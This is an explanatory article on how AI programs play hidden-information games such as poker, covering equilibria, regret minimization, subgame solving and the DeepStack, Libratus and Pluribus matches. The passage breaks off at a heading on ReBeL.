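# How AI Plays Hidden-Information and Negotiation Games, and What the Results Say About AI Progress

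## Why hidden information and negotiation make games hard for machines

In an imperfect-information game, some players know things that others do not. Poker players hide their cards. In Stratego, a board wargame, each side conceals the identity of its pieces, and in Diplomacy, a board game for seven, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Chess and Go are perfect-information games, in which both players see the whole board. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the founding papers of game theory used poker to illustrate their concepts, but machines mastered it later than chess or Go. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the main test game for poker programs, first lost to a machine in 2017, and Stratego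 and Diplomacy took longer still.

### Positions and information sets

The classic chess program combines search with an evaluation function, a design that Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The search follows sequences of possible moves and replies some way ahead, and the evaluation function scores how good the position at the end of each sequence looks for the program. The program then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score and that it will itself choose the move with the highest, until each move available now has a score. Later programs learned the evaluation function from games. A learned estimate of the result a player can expect from a position is called a *value function*. *Search* means computation during a game that looks ahead in this way to improve on what the program learned beforehand.

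All this works because a chess position is self-contained. A player can choose a good move knowing only where the pieces stand, without considering what either side would have done had the game gone differently.

A poker player cannot see the full position. Someone who holds two kings and faces a bet may be up against any of 1,225 hands, each of which makes a different position. The positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen, form an *information set*, and the player has to act the same way in all of them. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each information set. Chess has a best policy that involves no randomness, but rock-paper-scissors does not. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while one who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. A policy can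 also be enormous, because it has to cover every information set. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) puts the number of information sets in the no-limit hold'em used in computer competitions at about 6 × 10¹⁶¹.

When the result depends on an opponent whose policy is unknown, "best policy" has no obvious meaning. Game theorists usually use a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In a *two-player zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such games, the most a player can guarantee against any opponent equals the least the opponent can hold that player to. An equilibrium policy is therefore also the safest one. In a balanced game, or one in which the players take turns in the favoured seat, a player who follows it cannot lose on average against anyone.

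*Exploitability* measures how much a policy loses, compared with equilibrium play, to the opponent that counters it best. The measure is strict and sometimes too blunt. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, even though the first is the better player. For the same reason, a program can be superhuman, meaning better than the best human players in a stated format, and still be beatable.

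### A bluffing game

A game small enough to solve by hand illustrates these definitions. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call it Basic Endgame and solve it for any pot and bet size. Suppose the pot and the bet are both 1. The bettor draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser and looks at it, but the caller does not see it. The bettor can then check or bet 1. After a check, the stronger hand takes the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1, and then the stronger hand takes everything. The bettor should always bet with a winning card, since a bet wins at least the pot and sometimes the caller's 1 too. It is harder to work out how often the bettor should bet with a losing card and how often the caller should call.

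Folding is worth 0 to the caller. Calling wins 2 (the pot and the bet) against a bluff and loses 1 against a winning card. If a fraction *q* of all bets are bluffs, a call is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 on average, which is zero at *q* = 1/3. The caller should always fold if *q* is lower than this and always call if it is higher. At exactly 1/3, calling and folding are worth the same, so neither choice hurts the bettor. Winning and losing cards come up equally often and the bettor bets every winner, so the bettor reaches this fraction by bluffing with half of the losing cards.

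How often the caller should call depends on the bettor's options with a losing card. Checking is worth 0 to the bettor. A bluff wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, so against someone who calls with probability *c* it is worth (1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*. Bluffing and checking are worth the same when *c* = 1/2, so the caller should call half the time. Ferguson and Ferguson call this reasoning the indifference principle, in which each player mixes actions at the rate that makes the other player's options equally good.

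At these rates the bettor collects an average of 1.5 with a winning card and 0 with a losing one, or 0.75 overall. The table also gives the bettor's average winnings for other habits.

| Bettor's losing cards | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs with half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

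A bettor who never bluffs gets only 0.50 against a caller who notices and folds to every bet, and a bettor who always bluffs gets the same against a caller who always calls. Either habit has an exploitability of 0.25, or a quarter of the pot per hand. Smaller errors cost proportionately less. For example, a bettor who bluffs with 80 per cent of losing cards gets 0.60 against the best counter-strategy. The caller loses just as much from equivalent errors. If the caller calls 80 per cent of the time, the bettor can stop bluffing and collect 0.90.

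Equilibrium play can earn less than a strategy tailored to a weak opponent. Against someone who always calls, the bettor could earn 1.00 by never bluffing, while the equilibrium policy earns 0.75. Brown and Sandholm explain that poker programs have mostly accepted this because a player who shifts to exploit an opponent's weakness becomes exploitable in turn, and the opponent may change at any moment.

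Bluffing does not depend on psychology and can make money even against an opponent who knows the bluffer's strategy. *When to Hold ’Em* (Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela, 2021) replaces cards with dice and has one player write down a complete betting program and show it to a perfect opponent before play begins. With antes and bets of a dollar, a program that bets on 4, 5 and 6 loses 1/36 of a dollar per hand. A program that bets on 5, 6 and, as a bluff, the lowest roll, 1, wins 2/36. The best program bets on 5, on 6 and on two-thirds of the 1s, and wins about 3.3/36.

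### Why chess-style look-ahead fails

A chess-style program playing as the bettor with a losing card would look one move ahead and need a value for each of the two positions it can reach. If it uses equilibrium values, checking is worth 0, and betting is also worth 0 because the caller calls half the time. Because the two values are equal, the search gives no basis for choosing how often to bluff. If the program always bluffed, it would lose a quarter of the pot to any caller who noticed. Both values are correct as long as the caller calls half the time, but the caller has reason to do that only while the bettor bluffs at the right rate.

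*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) gives the same demonstration with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors counts double. The equilibrium is to play rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Every opening choice has an equilibrium value of 0, so a search that has only those three values to work from cannot recover the equilibrium percentages.

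A call is worth 3*q* − 1, which is +0.5 against a bettor who bluffs with every losing card and −1 against one who never bluffs. Even when the bettor holds a winner, whether the caller's policy is sensible depends on what the bettor would have done with a loser. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that the value of a decision depends both on the policies players follow afterwards and on those they used, or would have used in other circumstances, up to and at that moment. In chess, only the policies followed afterwards matter. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) conclude that a state described only by the actions and observations so far has no unique value, and that the search in AlphaZero, a self-taught chess and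 Go program, is therefore unsound in such games.

Search becomes possible again when the value function takes in more than a position. In Schmid's treatment, it takes in the public information and a probability for every hand that each player might hold, and returns a separate value for each of those hands. The computation required grows with the amount of hidden information. Sokota and colleagues count 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em and more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces in Stratego, so a method that has to list the possibilities is practical in Texas hold'em but infeasible in Stratego.

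### What self-play can guarantee

Most of the policies and value functions in this field come from *self-play*, which means training a system on games against copies of itself. In the naive version, each side repeatedly learns the best counter to the other's latest policy. In the bluffing game, this produces a cycle. Against a bettor who never bluffs, the caller learns to fold every time. The bettor then learns to bluff every time, the caller learns to call every time, and the bettor stops bluffing, which restarts the cycle. Each policy in the cycle is exploitable for 0.25.

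Averaging over the cycle gives the equilibrium in this game, half and half, only by coincidence. Raising the bet to 2 moves the equilibrium to bluffing with two-thirds of losing cards and calling a third of the time, but the cycle and its averages stay the same. Schmid gives a similar example, and also shows that the naive loop can cycle even under perfect information, unless each new counter-policy also plays well in positions that the current games never reach. The textbook claim that self-play provably converges in perfect-information zero-sum games, which appears in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), should be stated with this condition.

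Better algorithms track regret instead of switching straight to the best counter. A player's regret for an action is what that action would have earned over all the rounds so far, minus what the player actually earned. In one simple scheme, the player picks among the actions with positive regret, with probability proportional to their regret. The policies keep changing from round to round, but the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When this happens for both players, their *average* policies approach a Nash equilibrium.

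To sketch the proof, suppose the bettor has won *v* per round, and the average regrets of the bettor and caller are *r*₁ and *r*₂. By the definition of regret, no fixed policy would have earned the bettor more than *v* + *r*₁ per round against the caller's average play, and no fixed policy for the caller would have held the bettor's average play below *v* − *r*₂. Neither player can therefore gain more than *r*₁ + *r*₂ per round by switching from their average policy. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound Schmid quotes for the simple scheme puts each average regret under 0.015 after 10,000 rounds, so the pair of average policies is within 0.03 of equilibrium.

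Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the algorithm behind the best-known poker programs, tracks regret separately in each information set. Another way to stop self-play from cycling is *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a policy close to a reference policy while it learns. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computation and memory. Nobody has enough of either for a game with 10¹⁶¹ information sets, so real programs approximate the solution, and only testing can show how good the approximation is.

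### More players, and partners

In the proof, a single number *v* describes both players' results, because one player wins what the other loses. No such number exists for games with three players, or with two whose interests partly coincide. Every finite game still has an equilibrium, but researchers know of no efficient general method for finding one, and a player who finds one can still do badly by playing it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one independently are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

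The same problem can arise with two players if the game is not zero-sum. Schmid presents the game of chicken as two cars meeting at a crossroads. It is an equilibrium for either driver to stop while the other goes, but if each driver chooses the equilibrium in which the other stops, they crash. Equilibrium also guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Two allies who change their policies together may both profit at the expense of a third player.

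Self-play worked in six-player poker even though nothing guaranteed that it would. But poker players mostly compete with one another. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that when success depends on cooperating with people, self-play would not suffice even with infinite computation, because there may be arbitrarily many conventions for cooperating and humans use only a few of them. For example, a system trained from scratch against copies of itself, in a game that allows free communication, would almost certainly not arrive at English. It might cooperate perfectly with the copies and still be useless to an English-speaking partner. Conventions can also govern how players move. One self-play program reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game poorly unless the other players were copies of itself. Some researchers have tried to train human-compatible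 partners without human data, but by 2022 they had succeeded only in simplified settings.

Negotiation adds the problem of trust. In a two-player zero-sum game, talk is useless because any message that helped the speaker would hurt the listener, who does best to ignore it. In Diplomacy, one player's units can support another's attack, so players have reason to bargain, but promises are not binding and all moves take effect at once. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe Diplomacy as a game in which players must build trust in a setting that encourages them to trust no one. A program must estimate whether an ally will keep a promise and whether the ally believes the program's promises. Both estimates depend on how people actually behave, which the rules do not determine and which a program that has only played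 itself has had no chance to learn.

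## Poker: DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

Between 2016 and 2019, three programs beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em. DeepStack, built mainly at the University of Alberta, and Libratus, built at Carnegie Mellon University, played heads-up (one against one). Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played at tables of six. All three compute their policies with forms of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) and differ mostly in how they look ahead during a hand.

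In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Five public cards follow, three together and then two more one at a time. Players bet before the first public cards and again after each deal, so a hand has up to four betting rounds. "No-limit" means a player can bet any amount up to all their remaining chips. Two players must bet before the cards are dealt, and the larger of these forced bets is the big blind. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. In a two-player (heads-up) game, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and professionals regard a win rate of 50 mbb as sizable.

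### Regret matching and CFR

In *regret matching*, a player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regret. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among all actions with equal probability. The bluffing game with a pot of 1 and a bet of 1 illustrates the method.

In round 1 neither player has any regrets, so each chooses between their two actions with equal probability. The bettor therefore bets a winning card in a quarter of all deals and a losing card in another quarter. Calling every bet would have earned the caller ¼ × 2 − ¼ × 1 = 0.25 per deal, and always folding would have earned 0. Calling half the time earned 0.125. The regret for calling is therefore 0.25 − 0.125 = +0.125 and the regret for folding is 0 − 0.125 = −0.125, so in round 2 the caller always calls. Betting a winning card earned the bettor more than checking it, so the bettor bets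 every winning card from round 2 on. Bluffing with a losing card earned the same as checking it, so the bettor still bluffs half the time.

In round 2 the caller never folds, so the bluffs lose and the bettor stops bluffing. In round 3 the bettor bets only with winning hands. The caller calls every bet and earns −½ × 1 = −0.5, while folding would have earned 0. The regret for folding rises by 0.5, from −0.125 to 0.375, and the regret for calling stays at 0.125. In round 4 the caller folds with probability 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.125), or 75 per cent.

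| Round | Losing cards bluffed | Bets called | Regret for folding, after the round | Regret for calling, after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 0.500 | −0.250 |

A player who always switched to the best counter would have jumped to folding everything in round 4. Regret matching still takes earlier rounds into account. The policies keep swinging, but their averages approach the equilibrium rates of one half.

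CFR applies this procedure in every information set of a larger game. A player reaches most information sets only through their own earlier choices. If CFR weighted results by how likely those choices were, a policy that never raises would give no weight to what happens after a raise, and the player would never learn to play those positions. CFR therefore weights each result by the probability that the cards and the *other* players would lead to the information set, and leaves out the probability of the player's own choices. The weighted result is called the counterfactual value because it assumes the player tried to reach that information set. The regrets of the separate information sets add up to an upper bound on the player's regret for the whole game, so reducing each of them lowers that bound.

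No computer can visit every information set of hold'em in each round, so the poker programs sample. In Monte Carlo CFR, the computer simulates one hand at a time. It tries every action for one player, draws the other players' actions at random from their current policies, and updates the first player's regrets. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes two refinements that sped this up for Pluribus. Play in early rounds is nearly random and distorts the totals for a long time, so the program gives later rounds more weight. After 100 rounds, the first makes up about 0.02 per cent of the total, compared with 1 per cent under equal weights. The program also skips actions with very negative regret in 95 per cent of rounds. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the weighting made learning about three times faster, and that their changes to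 the skipping roughly doubled its speed.

### Grouping hands and bets

Heads-up limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 10¹³ decision points, and in 2015 researchers used a variant of CFR to solve it almost exactly. The no-limit game is far too large to go through even once. For almost 20 years the standard approach was *abstraction*, in which researchers built a smaller game that resembled the real one, solved that, and translated its solution back.

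Abstraction works on both bets and cards. Betting $100 differs little from betting $101, so the small game contains only a few bet sizes, and the program rounds an opponent's bet to the nearest of them. A king-high flush plays much like a queen-high flush, so the small game puts similar hands into one bucket and gives them all the same policy. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that an algorithm sorted the 2.4 billion different hands of the last betting round into 1.25 million buckets for Libratus. Pluribus used a much coarser grouping, with 200 buckets for each round after the first. In the second round, each bucket held 6,434 distinct situations on average.

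A program that relies on abstraction plays the small game well but has weaknesses in the real one. In 2015 Claudico, a program of this kind, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb. *Local best response*, a method by Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling, is a harsher test that uses full access to a program's action probabilities to find its weaknesses. At each decision, the method calculates how likely the program is to hold each hand, given its betting so far. It then picks the most profitable reply from a fixed list, assuming that nobody will bet again in that hand. This assumption is crude, and a perfect counter-strategy would win at least as much, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability.

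*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports how much local best response won from three programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition. It took 4,675 mbb from Hyperborean (2014), 4,020 from Slumbot (2016) and 3,302 from Act1 (2016). Each program lost more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. These were among the best programs of their day, so good results against other programs were very weak evidence of how exploitable a program was. Human opponents could not have won at such rates, because they cannot see a program's probabilities, but they could have stumbled on the same weaknesses. Local best response found no weakness in DeepStack and lost more than 350 mbb to it. The method can prove that a program is exploitable but not that it is safe, so a better search might still find a weakness in DeepStack.

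### Solving the rest of the hand during play

A program can work in much finer detail if it waits until the hand is under way and solves only the rest of it, which researchers call a *subgame*. A subgame begins from the public cards and the betting so far, with every combination of private cards still possible. But Brown and Sandholm (2017) stress in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that a program cannot solve a subgame in isolation, because the right policy there depends on play elsewhere in the game.

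The bluffing game shows how *unsafe* solving, which assumes that the opponent is following the rough plan, can go wrong. Suppose a program playing the caller has the equilibrium as its rough plan and recomputes its response to a bet. If it assumes that a third of bets are bluffs, as the plan implies, then calling and folding are both worth 0. "Always fold" therefore counts as a perfect solution, but an opponent who notices can bluff every time.

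*Safe* solving also uses the amount the opponent could expect with each possible card under the plan. For a bettor who has bet, that is 1.5 with a winner and 0 with a loser. The program solves a modified game in which the bettor looks at the card and may either take that amount and stop, or play on. If the caller calls with probability *c*, playing on is worth 1 + *c* with a winner and 1 − 2*c* with a loser. The bettor gains nothing by playing on with either card only if 1 + *c* ≤ 1.5 and 1 − 2*c* ≤ 0, which requires *c* = 1/2. The program thus recovers the equilibrium policy without analyzing any of the game before the bet.

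Libratus's designers measured the difference between safe and unsafe solving in versions of hold'em small enough for exact calculation. In one, unsafe solving of the last betting round lowered exploitability from 91 to 6 mbb, while safe solving lowered it only to 23. In another, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while safe solving lowered it to 10. Unsafe solving often plays very well but occasionally fails badly, a trade-off that came up again with Pluribus.

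### DeepStack: learned values

DeepStack solves a new subgame every time it must act, uses the result for that one action and then discards it, so it stores no policy for the whole game. Between actions it keeps two lists. One gives the probability of each hand DeepStack could hold, given its actions so far. The other gives a value for each hand the opponent could hold, and these values serve the same purpose as the 1.5 and 0 above. DeepStack updates both lists from its latest solution when it acts, and updates them for each new public card. It does not change them when the opponent acts, so it does not need to round the opponent's bets to sizes it has seen before.

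Early in a hand, solving to the end would still take far too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The network takes the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, and estimates a value for every hand each player might hold. The training data came from random situations rather than human games. The researchers solved 10 million situations set after the fourth public card and trained one network on the solutions. They then used that network to help solve another million situations set after the third card, and trained a second network on those solutions.

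A look-ahead of four actions cuts the problem from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a fold, a call, two or three bet sizes and an all-in bet cuts it to about 10⁷, which a single graphics card solves in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the bets are not limited in this way, exploitability stays below *k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*, where ε is the network's largest error, *T* is the number of CFR rounds, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants of the game. The proof does not apply when the bets are limited, but there is still good reason to expect low exploitability, and the local best response result is evidence for it.

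### Libratus: a blueprint and overnight repairs

Libratus starts from a complete policy for an abstracted game, called the blueprint. The blueprint covers the first two betting rounds in great detail, without grouping cards, and Libratus normally plays directly from it in those rounds. From the third round on, or earlier if little of the hand is left, Libratus solves the remaining subgame to the end, treating every hand separately. It then uses the blueprint only for the opponent's expected values, which it needs for safe solving.

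Whenever the opponent bets an amount missing from the current subgame, Libratus builds a new subgame that includes this bet and solves it, a technique called nested solving. In a small test game, rounding the opponent's bets left an exploitability of 1,465 mbb, compared with 119 mbb for nested safe solving. Libratus also varies its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so opponents cannot get used to them.

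The first two rounds still relied on rounding, which a self-improvement module was used to refine. The module collected the first-round bet sizes that the human players used most and that were furthest from any size in the blueprint. Overnight, it computed responses to some of them and added these to the blueprint. It used the players' bets to find gaps in the blueprint, not to model and exploit their habits, and the additions were meant to hold up against any opponent.

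Tests against Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 computer competition, suggest that solving during play made Libratus stronger. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 15, while full Libratus won by 63, with a margin of 28.

### Pluribus: several continuations

Solving to the end of the hand becomes impractical with more players because the subgame grows exponentially. DeepStack's method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires solving millions of subgames in advance. In their 2018 work on depth-limited solving, Brown, Sandholm and Amos found a way to cut look-ahead short that they reported takes orders of magnitude less computation than earlier methods. Pluribus extends the idea to six players.

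At the point where its look-ahead stops, Pluribus models each player still in the hand as choosing among four policies for the rest of the hand, rather than following one fixed policy. One is the blueprint. The other three are versions of the blueprint biased towards folding, calling or raising, made by multiplying the probability of that action by five and rescaling. The search solves for these choices as part of the game.

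In the bluffing game, the blueprint caller calls half the time, so every bluffing rate scores the same in the bettor's search. A version of this caller biased towards calling calls 5/6 of the time, and a version biased towards folding calls 1/6 of the time. A bettor who always bluffs averages 0.58 against the first, and a bettor who never bluffs averages 0.58 against the second. Only a bettor who bluffs with half of the losing cards gets 0.75 against both, so these two crude alternatives are enough to bring the search back to the equilibrium rate.

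In the 2018 version, only the opponent had this choice, which made the searching program too cautious. In Pluribus, the searching player has it too. Before acting, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it might hold, then plays the action for its actual hand, so that its bets don't reveal that hand.

Pluribus gave up safe solving. It assumes that opponents have so far played as it would have in their place, an assumption that carries no guarantee even heads-up. To limit the risk, it always solves again from the start of the current betting round and lets the opponents' policies change from that point. Brown and Sandholm argue that careful unsafe solving does better in head-to-head play. They also say it runs about four times faster in Pluribus, because most players fold most hands immediately and the program can ignore those hands.

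### Taking luck out of the score

Poker results are so noisy that even 80,000 hands may not separate two players of clearly different skill. The three research groups had a few weeks of professionals' time, so how they analyzed the results mattered almost as much as how well their programs played. The DeepStack and Pluribus evaluations used AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), which corrects each result for measurable luck.

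Whenever chance or the program makes a random choice with known probabilities, AIVAT estimates how good each possible outcome would be. It then adjusts the hand's result by subtracting the estimate for the outcome that occurred and adding the average estimate across all possible outcomes. In the bluffing game at equilibrium, the deal is worth 1.5 to the bettor if the card is a winner, 0 if it is a loser and 0.75 on average. A bettor who gets a winner and wins 2 was lucky by 0.75 in the deal, so the hand counts as 1.25. A bettor who gets a loser and checks was unlucky by 0.75, so the hand counts as 0.75 instead of 0. The long-run average stays at 0.75 per hand, but the variance falls by 60 per cent, from 0.94 to 0.375.

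The correction averages out to zero even when the estimates are poor, because it compares each estimate only with the average of the others. Poor estimates remove less noise but do not favour either side. AIVAT removes more noise by averaging over all the hands the program could have held, since the opponent could not see which one it was. It cannot correct for human players' choices because nobody knows their probabilities. Neil Burch and colleagues introduced the method in *AIVAT* (2016) and cut the standard deviation to about a third, so they needed only a tenth of the hands to reach the same certainty. In DeepStack's match, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85 per cent.

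The proof that AIVAT is unbiased holds only if the evaluator fixes the value estimates before looking at the data. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took the published hands from Pluribus's match and adjusted the estimates after seeing the results. With one set of estimates, all 14 players, including Pluribus, appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb at the same time, which is impossible. With other sets, they could make any player appear to have won or to have lost. They add that the original analysis of Pluribus was correct and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule.

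### The matches

| Match | Human players | Hands | Program's winnings (mbb per hand) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, November–December 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486, with AIVAT | over 20 standard errors from zero |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus against five humans | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48, with AIVAT | standard error 25, p = 0.028 |
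| Five copies of Pluribus against one human | 2 professionals, separately | 10,000 | 32, with AIVAT | standard error 15, p = 0.014 |

Of the three programs, DeepStack won by the largest margin but faced the weakest opponents. The International Federation of Poker helped recruit them from 17 countries. Each was to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, but only 11 finished. Only the top three won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so a player who fell well behind had little reason to continue or play carefully. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won 394 mbb, and its lead was statistically significant against 10 of them. The best player lost by 70 mbb, which could have been luck.

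Libratus's designers object that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the heads-up game, and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat earlier top programs. The first objection is sound, because DeepStack's match shows that it beat professionals, not that it was superhuman. On the second, DeepStack's designers had already argued that head-to-head results are a poor guide to how close a program is to equilibrium, and the local best response figures support this argument.

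Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the heads-up game, for 20 days. The four players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four, so they all had reason to keep trying even if they were losing to Libratus. Libratus beat all four individually. The p-value was calculated as if the hands were independent draws from an unchanging contest, which is not quite right because the program changed overnight and the humans adapted. But the error would have to be large to overturn the result, which is the most convincing of the three programs' results.

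In Brown and Sandholm's main experiment, Pluribus played 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It faced five at a time over 12 days. The professionals used aliases but knew which player was Pluribus. They were paid between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand from a pool of $50,000, depending on their results after correction for luck. Facebook AI calculated that Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar.

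Before the AIVAT correction, Pluribus had lost 70 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 88. This is compatible with anything from a loss of about 240 to a win of about 100, so the raw score does not contradict the corrected win of 48, but the claim that Pluribus won depends entirely on AIVAT. The test was also one-tailed, meaning it checked only whether Pluribus did better than break even. A two-sided 95 per cent interval around 48 would just include zero.

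In the other experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Each was paid $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies did not know who their opponent was and could not deliberately work together. Elias lost 40 mbb and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant on its own. Pluribus won in both experiments, and together the results make luck an unlikely explanation. The evidence that Pluribus beats top professionals is good, but weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

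### Computing costs

Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours. Brown and Sandholm estimate the cost at about $144 at 2019 cloud rates, which excludes the years of research and failed attempts before the final run. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors with less than 128 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chips, and spent between 1 and 33 seconds on each search.

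Libratus used 100 processors in its match. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *CMU Group Describes "Superhuman" Poker AI in Science* (2017) reports that the program used the centre's Bridges supercomputer both to work out its strategy and to play. The Go program AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol in 2016. Pluribus played six-player poker, in theory a harder game than Libratus's, with only two processors. It needed fewer because of better algorithms, above all one that limited how far ahead the program searched. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this limit reduced the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000, though they could not afford to measure each innovation against human players.

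### Six players without a guarantee

With six players, CFR is no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and equilibrium play is no longer guaranteed to avoid losing on average. Brown and Sandholm set a practical goal of building a program that consistently beats strong humans, without trying to restore these guarantees or settle what the right theoretical goal would be.

CFR still has some guarantees in any finite game. A player's average regret shrinks towards zero, so over the course of training the player does about as well as the best single policy could have done against what the others played. CFR also eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, then actions that become worse in this sense once the first ones are gone, and so on. This rules out many blunders but is far from guaranteeing that the player will win.

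Poker itself probably explains the rest. Good players fold most hands at the first opportunity, so a six-player hand soon becomes a contest between two or three. Once two remain, they are competing for a fixed pot, so one's gain is again the other's loss. The rules forbid collusion, and the researchers asked the professionals not to collude. Players also have little to offer one another, so they don't form partnerships that a program trained alone would fail to understand.

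The structure of poker's hidden information also helps. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, point out that two players' private cards can be combined in only about 1.6 million ways, few enough to hold in memory. The number grows rapidly with more players, but poker-specific shortcuts make the amount of computation depend on the hands one player might hold, not on all combinations. Zhang and Sandholm write that Pluribus would not have been feasible without these shortcuts. Its success shows that self-play with search can work with more than two players, but poker is an unusually favourable case.

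### Poker programs since Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Pluribus but withheld the code, because people play poker for money online and the program could have done harm there. Later work on specialised programs has focused more on reducing the poker knowledge they need than on beating professionals again. ReBeL (2020) learned its value function through self-play with search, and its designers intended the method for other games too.

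Most recently, Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, drop search altogether. They train a neural network by self-play and let it act directly, without look-ahead, subgame solving or a hand-picked list of raise sizes. They trace much of the earlier difficulty to noise. Standard training methods judge an action partly by what happened later in the game, including the players' random choices. In chess this randomness fades as the program improves, but a good poker player keeps mixing actions. Fan and Farina replace the sampled later choices with an average over all the choices the policy might have made. This is much the same idea as AIVAT, applied to learning instead of scoring.

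In games small enough for exact measurement, their method lowered exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with carefully tuned rivals. In heads-up no-limit hold'em it beat Slumbot, which shows that a strong poker program no longer needs the blueprints and subgames the field relied on from 2017 to 2019. An earlier version of Slumbot had proved highly exploitable when tested with local best response, so the win does not show that the new program is hard to exploit or that it would beat Libratus.

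## Fog of War chess and search methods meant for many games

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi with a single algorithm, while the strong poker programs could play only poker. DeepStack's designers used expert knowledge to choose its training situations, and its look-ahead relied on hold'em players acting in turn and seeing every bet. From 2020 on, researchers tried to replace such programs with one method for any two-player zero-sum game. ReBeL, from Facebook, and Student of Games, mostly from DeepMind, both do this by changing what counts as a position.

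### Public belief states

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, the paper that introduced ReBeL, explains the change with a simple card game. Two players each receive one of 52 cards and take turns choosing to fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, 156 numbers in all. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card. Both players hear the announcement and see the action, so both can update the probability that the player holds each card.

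Nobody has private information in the second version, yet the two games are strategically identical. A player in the first version also has a policy for every possible card, and the theory assumes that each player knows the other's policy. In the second version, the players share a *public belief state*, which consists of everything that everyone can see, plus the probability of each piece of private information each player might have (here 2 × 52 = 104 numbers).

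In the bluffing game, facing a bet is worth 0 to the caller if the bettor bluffs at the equilibrium rate and 0.5 if the bettor always bluffs. These are different public belief states, though chess-style look-ahead treats them as one position. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single equilibrium value, so a program can learn a value function for these states and use it in search. In chess, where nothing is hidden, the public belief state is the position.

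### ReBeL: learning the values by self-play

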